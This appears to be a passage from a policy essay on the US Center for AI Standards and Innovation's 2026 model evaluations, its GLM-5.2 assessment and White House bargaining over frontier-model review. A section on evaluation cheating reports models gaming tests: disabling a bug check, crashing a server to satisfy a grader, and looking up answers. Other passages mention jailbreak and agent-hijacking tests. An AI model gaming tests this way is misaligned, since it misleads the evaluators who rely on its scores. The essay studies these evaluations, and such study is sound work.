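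Testers next need access to the model, and developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards. There are two kinds of safeguard. System-level safeguards are separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which a developer can switch off for a tester. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the model learned in training. In its comparison published in July 2026, the centre measured American models' abilities with the filters off and the trained refusals still in place. The version a company supplies therefore determines whether the test measures what a model can do or what a member of the public can get it to do.

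Evaluators then choose the tests, usually from those they already have. CAISI described its existing tests in December 2025, while advertising for staff and partners. For hacking, it tested whether models could find software flaws, write attacks that exploit them and automate an attacker's work. For biology and chemistry, it tested abilities such as predicting and designing biological molecules. The description does not mention tests of whether a model might act on its own against its operators' wishes. Evaluators will not measure a danger they have no test for unless somebody finds the time to build one.

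When running tests, staff also have to decide how much effort to put into getting the best performance from a model, because the set-up affects the score. The centre reports that its scores on one popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different prompts and tools and limits how much text a model may produce. If it uses the same set-up every time, it can still compare models, even though each score may be too low.

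The results go to the developer, and because improvements are voluntary, the developer decides what to fix. Through the TRAINS taskforce, some officials in other agencies can also learn about a model's capabilities long before the public does.

The last step is publication, and the centre seems to keep its results private by default. It had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased, but NIST's list of the centre's news includes only four reports on particular models. The comparison is rough, because the centre does not explain what it counts as one evaluation, and one of the four reports covered several models. Still, most of the work clearly stayed private, even before the centre reportedly stopped publishing its research.

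### What a company can keep back

A company can refuse or limit access, hand over a model too late for a thorough test, or end the arrangement. The centre therefore has a reason to keep companies comfortable with the terms, since an offended company may not submit its next model for testing.

The announcements do not set out the agreements' confidentiality terms, so outsiders cannot tell what the centre may publish. Suppose the centre finds that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. If the agreement protects only trade secrets, the centre could publish the finding without the technical details. If the company must approve any publication, the public will learn of the finding only if the company agrees. If the model's existence is confidential, the centre cannot name it.

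CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computing between organisations, to study ways of evaluating models while keeping data confidential. Such methods might make companies more willing to share, because they could let evaluators test a model without the company disclosing everything behind it. CAISI and the companies would still need to agree on who may publish the results.

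None of this applies to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The centre needs no permission to test a model that a Chinese developer has published, and owes the developer no confidentiality. This is an innocent reason why a body that tests many American models might mostly publish reports about Chinese ones.

The need for companies' consent can't be the whole explanation, though. The institute and its British counterpart published two joint tests of American models under the 2024 agreements, so tests that need consent can still be published. American companies also release some open-weight models, which the centre could assess without permission, but NIST's list includes no reports on them.

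### The assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the centre's routine most clearly. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and NIST (2026) published the results on 17 July.

The evaluators downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers, so Z.ai could not see the tests or alter the model during them. They used the compressed version that Z.ai appears to offer its customers, with the settings Z.ai recommends. To check their setup, they repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results. They also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, because the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

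They then compared GLM-5.2 with several other models. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
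| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

The choice of test can greatly change the measured gap between two models. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 is less than six points behind GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private, it is 36 points behind, far more than the margins of error of 2.6 to 4.5 points. This may be because the models' training data included public test questions. PortBench may also be harder, which would spread the scores out.

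The centre placed the models on one scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how difficult those tasks are. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model has an even chance, the higher-scoring one has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91 per cent.

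On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The centre found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on the centre's own software test, a result buyers would have had trouble finding out for themselves.

The evaluators also checked GLM-5.2's safeguards. They gave it 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It refused most of them both times. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

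Another set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or document. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for the American models.

The biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. A model that gave long, confident but useless instructions would look as dangerous as one whose instructions worked. This is a defensible test of safeguards, but a poor measure of how much the model would help someone build a weapon.

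The published assessment contains no test of whether GLM-5.2 would resist its operators. It also has no section on whether the model repeats Chinese Communist Party talking points, although the AI Action Plan asks for such evaluations. Staff evidently do not apply every written instruction in every report.

### How models cheated on the tests

When a body reuses a test, it also inherits the test's faults. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* examined how models had exploited faults in the centre's own tests. It defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how evaluators have built it. Models sometimes find the answer somewhere they should not have access to, or satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task.

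For the study, the centre built an AI tool to search the transcripts of old evaluations for suspicious behaviour, and people checked every case of successful cheating it reported. The tool may have missed some cases, so the figures are minimums.

On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, models found the answers online in 0.3 per cent of the transcripts. GPT-5 did so three times and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, once. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had five models attempt 498 programming tasks once each. In two of those 2,490 attempts, o3 looked up a later version of the software that already contained the fix. In five others, the smaller o4-mini passed without properly fixing the bug, for example by disabling the check that revealed it.

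Cheating was more common on the centre's private version of CVE-Bench, appearing in 4.8 per cent of transcripts. The benchmark asks models to exploit known software flaws. In one task, GPT-4o had to write a request that would use a flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so GPT-4o passed.

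These errors are small for most purposes, but an error of nearly five points could reverse the order of two closely matched models. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. In one comparison, all 14 models tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer from clues in the question, and none succeeded.

The centre had trusted these tests before anyone searched the transcripts. Several models had exploited the same loopholes in CVE-Bench. But the search worked partly because routine testing had produced a large archive of transcripts from different models doing the same tasks. The centre planned to adopt a repaired version of CVE-Bench and advised other evaluators to review their own transcripts.

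The study also shows how a measurement agency tends to see a problem. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* does not try to establish whether a model knew it was breaking the rules, explaining that an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way. It calls models' willingness to ignore the spirit of their instructions a separate and important issue. Someone worried about loss of control would probably have started with that issue, as the British institute did in a follow-up. CyberScoop reports that every model tested in the follow-up tried to cheat.

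### The slower routine of standards

NIST's measurement scientists work out how to measure something and how uncertain the result is. In its standards work, NIST brings companies, researchers and officials together to agree on voluntary practices. It usually starts by asking for information or holding a workshop, then publishes a draft, collects comments and revises the text, sometimes more than once.

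The centre's AI 800 series comes from this tradition. AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. The choice of statistical model can change the margin of error. An evaluator who cares only about an AI model's score on 40 particular puzzles has less uncertainty to report than one who treats those puzzles as a sample of all possible hacking tasks. AI 800-4 collects practitioners' views and published research on monitoring AI systems after release.

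The centre also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It aims for people to adopt AI agents with confidence, for agents to work securely on their users' behalf, and for different companies' agents to work together. Safety is part of this, mostly as something customers need before they will buy them.

In July 2026 NIST opened a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, to grade models on data that developers have not seen. Using unseen data should prevent some of the cheating the centre found. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). The platform compares how well models perform in those fields, and NIST did not present it as a test of dangerous abilities.

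Reaching consensus takes time. In summer 2024 the institute published draft guidelines on managing the risk of misuse, and it published a second draft that winter. NIST's list of the centre's news, which runs to spring 2026, includes no final version.

The AI Action Plan called for work on AI incidents in July 2025. Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants, whose findings NIST published in November. By then, sixteen months after the plan, NIST had not yet revised its main guide to handling security incidents. It plans to do so in response to the findings, and is considering a second part on AI systems that cause harm through misuse or malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

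AI companies move faster than NIST. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had reached Opus 4.8 by early July, while NIST took longer than that to write up its workshop.

This comparison is a little unfair to NIST, since good advice can outlast the models that prompted it. NIST can also move quickly, as it did when it published the October 2026 practices on runaway agents before the workshop report. According to ExecutiveGov, members of a NIST consortium still had time to comment on the practices.

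### What the centre has published

The table below counts documents that the centre published, alone or with partners, from 2024 to November 2026. It draws on NIST's news list, CAISI's research blog and later announcements. It includes only documents with findings, methods or guidance, and excludes agreements, events, requests for information and work published by others. Drafts of the same guideline count as one document, and each document appears only under its main subject. The sources may omit some publications, so the totals are minimums.

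| Main subject | Documents | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method | 8 | AI 800-3 and AI 800-4; drafts on benchmarks and on uplift; an international list of good practices; posts on measurement science, on cheating and on searching transcripts |
| Chinese models | 3 | Reports on several DeepSeek models, on DeepSeek V4 Pro and on GLM-5.2 |
| American models before release | 2 | Joint tests with the British institute |
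| Agents and their security | 2 | Posts on AI agents and on competitions to attack AI systems |
| Misuse in general | 1 | Draft guidelines, in two versions |
| Loss of control | 1 | Practices for incidents with agents |
| Cyber alone | 0 | Hacking tests appear inside other documents |
| Biology and chemistry alone | 0 | Biology tests appear inside other documents |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the newest item, a draft that the centre released for comment on 24 November. Uplift is how much an AI system improves the performance of the people using it. It could mean how much closer a beginner gets to making a weapon or how much more an office worker gets done, and the centre's tasks include measuring productivity as well as danger.

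The company Scale AI also released a public chemistry test, DualChem, in the autumn. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Because DualChem grew out of a partnership with the centre, the two zeros in the table understate the centre's interest in weapons. Some of the centre's weapons work is also likely to be secret.

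Nearly half of the documents are about how to evaluate models, as one would expect from a body inside a measurement agency. Such work is also uncontroversial. One document is classified under loss of control, and counting the posts about cheating there would raise the total to three.

The clearest change is in whose models the reports cover. Both reports on American models date from 2024, and all three on Chinese models came after Lutnick changed the centre's tasks in June 2025. Routine alone would not produce such a switch, so Lutnick's order probably mattered more here. The centre's tests changed much less. To plot GLM-5.2 against earlier models, it used results from Cybench and CVE-Bench, as it had in its 2025 report on DeepSeek.

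### Measurable risks and trusted results

Critics could reasonably argue that these routines favour dangers that are easy to measure. A hacking test gives a clear result, because the model either breaks in or it doesn't. Once a body has run the same test on ten models, it has a chart that managers want to extend, and a danger without a test never appears on it. The GLM-5.2 assessment used nine capability tests, none designed to measure whether a model would try to escape control.

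Some dangers may also arise before a model reaches the centre. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, asked NIST in a formal comment to address companies' internal use of advanced agents, particularly to automate AI research. A test shortly before public release would come too late to address such use. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier models are exposing the limits of current testing.

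The argument for routine testing is that repeated tests make a result worth trusting. The centre could correct Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 only because it had run the same tests on other models. A new test for scheming might produce an alarming number that nobody knew how to interpret and that a company could easily dismiss. Developers may also be more willing to hand over their models to a body with predictable methods. The Federation of American Scientists wants decisions about AI to rest on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions, and repeatable tests are a good way to supply that evidence.

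This is a good argument for keeping the old tests, but a weaker one for delaying new ones. The established hacking tests were once new too, and the study of cheating shows that they had faults nobody had noticed. Outsiders also cannot verify unpublished results, so much of the benefit disappears when the centre publishes only a few of its evaluations.

It is harder to judge how much of the imbalance comes from routine, because the centre's mandate pushes in the same direction. Its instructions on NIST's page for the centre are still to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". A centre that followed them exactly would therefore publish much the same work as one that simply ran the tests it had. The October practices suggest that the routines can handle loss of control when somebody puts it on the agenda, since NIST wrote the practices through its ordinary standards process.

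The centre also replaces tests that stop being useful, at least in some fields. All the models in the GLM-5.2 comparison scored 95 per cent or more on each of its three mathematics tests, so those tests can no longer rank them. In software, where public tests were becoming unreliable, the centre wrote a new test called PortBench. It has not published a comparable test for loss of control.

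## How officials bargained over frontier models in 2026

While the American centre ran its usual tests in 2026, higher-ranking officials argued about what to do with the models. Much of that argument was inter-agency bargaining, in which officials with different duties and unequal influence negotiate a government decision.

Suppose a treasury secretary wants a company to hold back a new model for two months because he fears attacks on banks, while a commerce secretary wants it on sale next week. If they settle on a month, they have bargained. If the president tells them both to allow the release, he has given a command. If the company's chief executive phones the commerce secretary to complain about the wait, that is lobbying, because the executive is trying to influence a decision she has no official part in making.

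Real cases mix all three. A company may lobby one official to bargain harder against another, while both officials may want the president to give a command. Some people are also hard to classify. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's chief adviser on AI until early 2026, when he left for the president's council of outside science advisers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He no longer ran anything in government but could still reach the president by phone.

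Most of what outsiders know about these arguments comes from unnamed officials talking to reporters. An official who does this is often trying to win the argument he is describing, so his account of who was reckless or slow needs some discounting. Several of the articles also retell the same few stories from Politico, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, so five articles may rest on two or three witnesses. (The Daily Beast relays a Politico source who said the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was "very frustrated" with leaks, which was itself a leak.)

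### The director who lasted four days

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he was out of the job after four days.

Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time over military use of its models. The Pentagon had wanted unrestricted use, and Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was declaring the company a supply chain risk, according to the Associated Press's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026).

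Accounts of what happened to Burns differ. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that he was forced out after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A Wall Street Journal story, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also says the White House asked him to resign, and adds that some officials blamed the feud. The Commerce Department's account is milder. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an official told Mitchell (2026) that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and other sources said Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The department chose Chris Fall, a scientist who had held senior posts at the Department of Energy.

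Both accounts can be true, since the department may have changed direction because the White House told it to. Commerce did not explain why its first choice had become unsuitable within days.

The timing makes it harder to describe this as a White House policy on Anthropic. On 17 April Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presents the meeting as a sign of improving relations. Commerce had replaced Burns by 23 April. The White House could reasonably have wanted better relations with Anthropic without wanting a former employee of the company in charge of testing its models. But Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and nobody is reported to have objected to that.

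The centre's technical findings did not affect this decision. According to the reports, the White House ordered it and the Commerce Department offered little resistance. Whether Trump gave the order himself is unclear.

### How the June order came about

The argument over testing became serious that spring, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model frightened banks and security officials. Officials disagreed about how much review the government should ask for and which agency should do it.

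Officials disagreed about how much review frontier models should get, according to unnamed White House officials cited by TechCentral.ie. Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, were the "hawks", who feared that such models could end up in China. Wiles and Bessent were in a middle group that wanted companies to voluntarily show new models to the government first. Sacks and his allies worried that any testing could slow companies down.

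The disagreement over who should be in charge cut across these groups. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, both wanted more attention to security, but E&E News reported that they quarrelled over their responsibilities and that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, cites a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who would control model evaluations. While the order was being drafted, White House officials had the centre take down its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources.

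A leaked draft assigned the classified testing to the NSA and assigned NIST to help define which models would qualify. Reports differ on how long the government would have had each model before release. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) describes one version with a window of up to 90 days and says some companies preferred about 14. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) cites a New York Times report of between 14 and 90 days, while SiliconANGLE (2026) cites Politico's figure of at least 90. There may have been several drafts, or people may have read the same clause differently.

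Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

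The rest of the story comes from anonymous sources. Sacks phoned Trump that morning, and one official complained that he had done so "unbeknownst to anybody". Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models, made similar calls, according to Fortune (2026). Politico's account, as retold by The Daily Beast, says Sacks had earlier supported what the group was doing but then changed his mind.

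Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls were lobbying, and Semafor reports that the campaign worked because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff who already wanted AI to move faster. OpenAI, however, reportedly supported the order. The activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had just urged the president to go further by making testing mandatory.

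Wiles and Bessent had not expected the cancellation and were unhappy about it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's Chinese-language summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation published in September. They pressed Trump to reconsider, and he agreed to sign a much reduced version, which he did on 2 June, less than two weeks after the cancelled ceremony.

The signed executive order allows a review window of up to 30 days, down from 90 in an outline seen by Washington Technology's sister publication (*Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, also gives up to 30 days. The reduction may be a little smaller than it looks, because the press describes the 90 days as time before a model's public release, whereas the 30 days end when the first trusted partners get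 the model.

Another, less noticed change guaranteed NIST a part in designing the classified process. In the final text, the commerce secretary acts "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology", words missing from the earlier draft that Politico reported. Nobody has publicly explained who asked for the change.

Security officials benefited from the order. The Wall Street Journal's sources called it a win for Cairncross and Bessent. Some other officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order assigned a new group work the centre was already doing. The reports trace the government's alarm to Mythos and to what Anthropic said about it, but mention no finding by the centre that influenced the drafters.

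### A bargaining example with invented numbers

A small model shows how a proposal for 90 days could shrink to 30. The officials and their preferences are invented.

One official proposes how long the government may have each model for review, and a second official must agree. The first wants 90 days and the second wants 15. If they do not agree, there is no review, which is the same as a window of zero days. Each official dislikes a result in proportion to its distance from the number he wants.

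For the second official, no review is 15 days away from his ideal. He will therefore accept any window x that is no further away than that:

|x − 15| ≤ 15, which means 0 ≤ x ≤ 30

He would rather have 25 days than nothing, because 25 is only ten days too long, but he would prefer nothing to 40. At exactly 30 he is indifferent and, by assumption, says yes. The first official knows all this and wants the longest window he can get, so he proposes 30.

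The result, 30 days, is twice what the reluctant official wanted and a third of what the keen one wanted. It is well below the midpoint between them, 52.5 days. The keen official's ideal hardly matters, because he would propose 30 days whether he wanted 60 or 300.

Small changes to the set-up alter the answer a good deal:

| Change to the example | Window agreed |
|---|---|
| None | 30 days |
| The reluctant official writes the proposal, and the keen one can only accept or refuse | 15 days |
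| Without a deal, companies would give the government 14 days anyway | 16 days |
| A third official, who wants 10 days, must also agree | 20 days |
| The reluctant official minds each extra day twice as much as each missing one | 22 days |
| Without a deal, Congress would impose 60 days | 60 days |

In the third row, companies would hand over their models for 14 days without any order, so the reluctant official already has nearly what he wants and will give up almost nothing to get a deal. A generous voluntary offer from industry can therefore shorten the official window.

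The model also explains how proposals can fail. Suppose the keen official wrongly believes that his colleague wants a 45-day review. He proposes 90 days, his colleague refuses, and the government has no review until he proposes a shorter one.

The example resembles the events of May and June 2026 only because its numbers were chosen to produce 30 days. It shows how such bargaining could work, but it isn't evidence of how the order was made. Nobody outside the government knows what windows the officials privately wanted, or whether they bargained over the number at all. Someone may have picked 30 days because a month is easy to remember.

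### Mythos and Fable go offline

On Friday 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed a much stricter measure on Anthropic. The Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable, the company's two most advanced models, which meant cutting off foreign access. Anthropic responded by taking both offline for everyone.

Most of what is known about the preceding days comes from Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company, and that the threat had not been needed to get Anthropic to withdraw its access. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Bessent to say that users could jailbreak the models,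 and the controls followed a day later.

The two sides disagree about nearly everything else. Administration officials said Anthropic had known about the jailbreak risk, released the models anyway and refused to treat the problem as real. The company's side said it had never refused to fix the issue and the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable. Accounts of the reason for the controls also differ. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributes them to suspicions that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos, and does not mention Amazon's call as the trigger.

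Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the June order. The complaint is odd because the order was voluntary and had given agencies 60 days to build the classified process for measuring models, so on 12 June there was little for Anthropic to comply with yet.

Anthropic says it had government approval. If so, one part of the government had allowed what another part stopped, which would be good evidence that agencies had conflicting aims. But no official has confirmed the approval, and the company has an obvious interest in claiming it.

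Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that set off the confrontation, but accounts of his influence differ. Transformer considers his department's authority largely a formality and describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence between Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Axios gives Lutnick a bigger role. In its June account of who held power over AI policy, sources who had thought him out of favour said the episode had restored his standing, and he was soon at the G7 summit discussing wider access to advanced models. His part in the decision remains uncertain because these accounts rely on anonymous officials.

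The centre knew more about the technical side of the models than most of the officials involved. It seems to have tested the disputed model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. It relays a Politico list of seven officials who were weighing in, which includes Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and the head of Commerce's export control bureau, but not Fall.

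A good test could have helped resolve this dispute. Nearly all models can be jailbroken to some degree, and even Axios's account acknowledges that perfect resistance may be impossible. The important question was how much more dangerous help an attacker could get from a jailbroken Fable than from other models. The centre has the tools to measure something like this. If it did, nobody has published the result, and the controls came one day after a company's phone call.

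Fall became more prominent once the models were offline. He held technical meetings in Washington with Anthropic and administration officials. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he was behind the talks on restoring access. Cairncross was also holding his own technical meetings, and by then he and Bessent were quarrelling more openly. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his White House allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together.

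Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening the models. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, an ally of Sacks, kept pushing for demands friendlier to industry. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after nearly three weeks and said the company had dealt with the government's concerns. The technical talks may well have produced the fixes that let him lift them. If so, this would be the clearest case in 2026 of the centre's expertise affecting a decision, though it would have affected how the controls ended and not whether to impose them.

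Much less is publicly known about GPT-5.6, OpenAI's next model. Transformer reports that the administration delayed it and then approved it, and that the centre played only a minor part in both decisions. There is no public account of which officials wanted the delay, what they feared or what changed their minds. It is also unclear whether the vulnerabilities the British institute found in the model influenced the administration.

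OpenAI got through this more easily than Anthropic did. It had supported the June order and was on better terms with the administration, so favouritism is one possible explanation. GPT-5.6 may also have worried officials less, or OpenAI may have fixed the model's problems before release. The centre's results would help to decide between these explanations, but they are not public. Saying that the government "approved" a model is also awkward, because the order states that it does not require preclearance.

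### A centre without a permanent head

Fall resigned as head of the centre on 20 July after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight* counts him as the third head to leave in about a year. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

The administration did not give a reason. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was temporary, and Raman had spent some weeks looking at candidates for the permanent job. This is plausible, because Fall had come in at very short notice. But in April the department had announced that he "brings the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead the world in evaluating models, which does not sound like a description of a temporary director.

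No source says that he left because he lost a fight with Cairncross or the White House, but the centre was losing influence at about the same time. Early in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The named participants included Commerce and Homeland Security but not the centre.

An acting head usually bargains from a weak position because other officials expect him to leave soon. Raman is also responsible for the rest of NIST, and may have to weigh the centre's interests against those of NIST's other laboratories.

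The informal reporting line to the White House that emerged in the autumn could weaken Commerce further. Two former officials described it to the Associated Press anonymously to protect current staff, and the story does not identify the White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. If the story is right, the White House can get test results without going through the commerce secretary, who then loses one of the few advantages his department had in these disputes. The centre's staff might still gain, because their findings previously had to pass through NIST and Commerce before reaching anyone who could act on them, and seem to have had little effect in June.

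### The plan that failed and the Super Intelligence Force

Through the summer, senior officials met almost daily to discuss possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). One idea was an industry body, funded by AI companies, that would set standards for the most advanced models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order to create such a body circulated inside the administration, citing two people who had seen the draft.

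According to UDN's summary, Musk, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, each went to Trump separately to object. They feared that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would control the new body. Trump decided against it. Sacks also opposed more regulation, and some officials were so frustrated with him that they privately looked into whether his investments gave him a reason to block it.

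The objection from Musk and the others had some merit, because a regulator funded and staffed by the leading companies could put their rivals at a disadvantage. But Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross all favored more oversight and lost the argument, which shows that the daily meetings had little influence once the president had made up his mind.

On 4 October Trump put a new group, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, leads the force, which reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The others named were Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reportedly has 120 days to deliver a report, which would be due at the start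 of February 2027.

None of the four comes from Commerce, even though it houses the government's main civilian testers. The Treasury and the national cyber director's office are also missing, so Bessent and Cairncross have no named place in the group, but Michael, one of the hawks, is a member. In *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, DiMolfetta (2026) expects Clayton to lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual work for the head of the intelligence agencies.

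The force may still consult all these departments, and the four people named are not its full membership. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes its task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". A chairman from outside the quarrel could do that better than Bessent or Cairncross would have. But the chairman has less reason than a commerce secretary to care about the quality of the centre's tests, unless his report depends on them.

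### Agency contests or the president's choices?

Krasner objected that a president is more than one bargainer among several, and his objection applies to all of these episodes. Trump had chosen every cabinet member involved. He stopped the May order in a morning, turned down the industry regulator after months of work by his own staff, and then handed the whole subject to someone else.

But appointing people who disagree does not settle a policy. Trump's public complaints about the May draft were all that it would slow American companies down. Nothing suggests that he cared whether the NSA or NIST measured a model's hacking ability. The leaked draft gave the NSA the leading role, and the order he signed kept it. Most likely, the president decided how burdensome the review would be and left his officials to fight over who would do it. Krasner could readily accept this, since he allowed that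 agencies pursue their own aims where a president is not paying attention.

If Trump takes the place of the reluctant official in the invented example, he could refuse 90 days in May and accept 30 in June with the same fixed preference throughout. His apparent reversal would also be bargaining, because Wiles and Bessent had to find a version he would sign. Both explanations predict the same outcome here, so no amount of detail about phone calls will show which is right.

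The export controls are the best evidence for bargaining. There is no report that Trump personally chose them, although he could have reversed them at any time and let them stand for nearly three weeks. A measure aimed at foreign users seems to have ended with American customers losing access too, and a White House official told Axios "we never wanted this to happen". This looks like the kind of result Allison expected from bargaining, one that no participant had intended, although an official would have reason to say that about any decision that turned out badly.

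The saying that officials' positions follow from their jobs fits this case reasonably well. The treasury secretary worried about banks, and the cyber director wanted control of cyber policy. The commerce secretary fits less neatly, because his job is to promote American business, yet he signed the year's harshest measure against an American company. But his department also runs export controls, so one or another of his duties could explain almost anything he did. Sacks still opposed heavy review after he left his post, though he reportedly supported the order for a while in between.

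Allison's theory explains less well how people became involved in these decisions. He expected officials to bargain through regular channels, but Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the administration had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier models, and that policy depended on whoever had last spoken to the president. They wanted the order signed, so they were not neutral about the call that stopped it, but their description fits both May and June. Sacks, who called on 21 May, and Jassy, who called on 11 June, were both outside the departments concerned, and each call came just before a major decision.

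A small testing body does badly under such conditions because its influence depends on someone being required to ask for its results before deciding, and nobody was required to ask for them in June. The centre had already tested the model when Jassy rang Bessent, but Fall's technical meetings with Anthropic were on the following Monday, three days after the controls.

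## Who decides what is published

The American centre seems to have tested Anthropic's disputed model shortly before the export controls of June 2026, but it has not published the results. A finding can stay out of public view because an agency has classified it, a company supplied the information in confidence, a superior ordered silence, or the testing body chose not to publish. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies, although the reason determines who may still read the finding and who could release it.

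### Four reasons for not publishing

Classification is a legal status for information whose release could harm national security. Officials with a security clearance and a reason to know may read classified information, and anyone who leaks it risks prosecution. The agency that classified the information or the president can declassify it. A civilian testing body cannot release another agency's secrets, even if its staff think the information is harmless. But NIST says the centre's task is to lead "unclassified evaluations", so most of its findings should not be classified to begin with.

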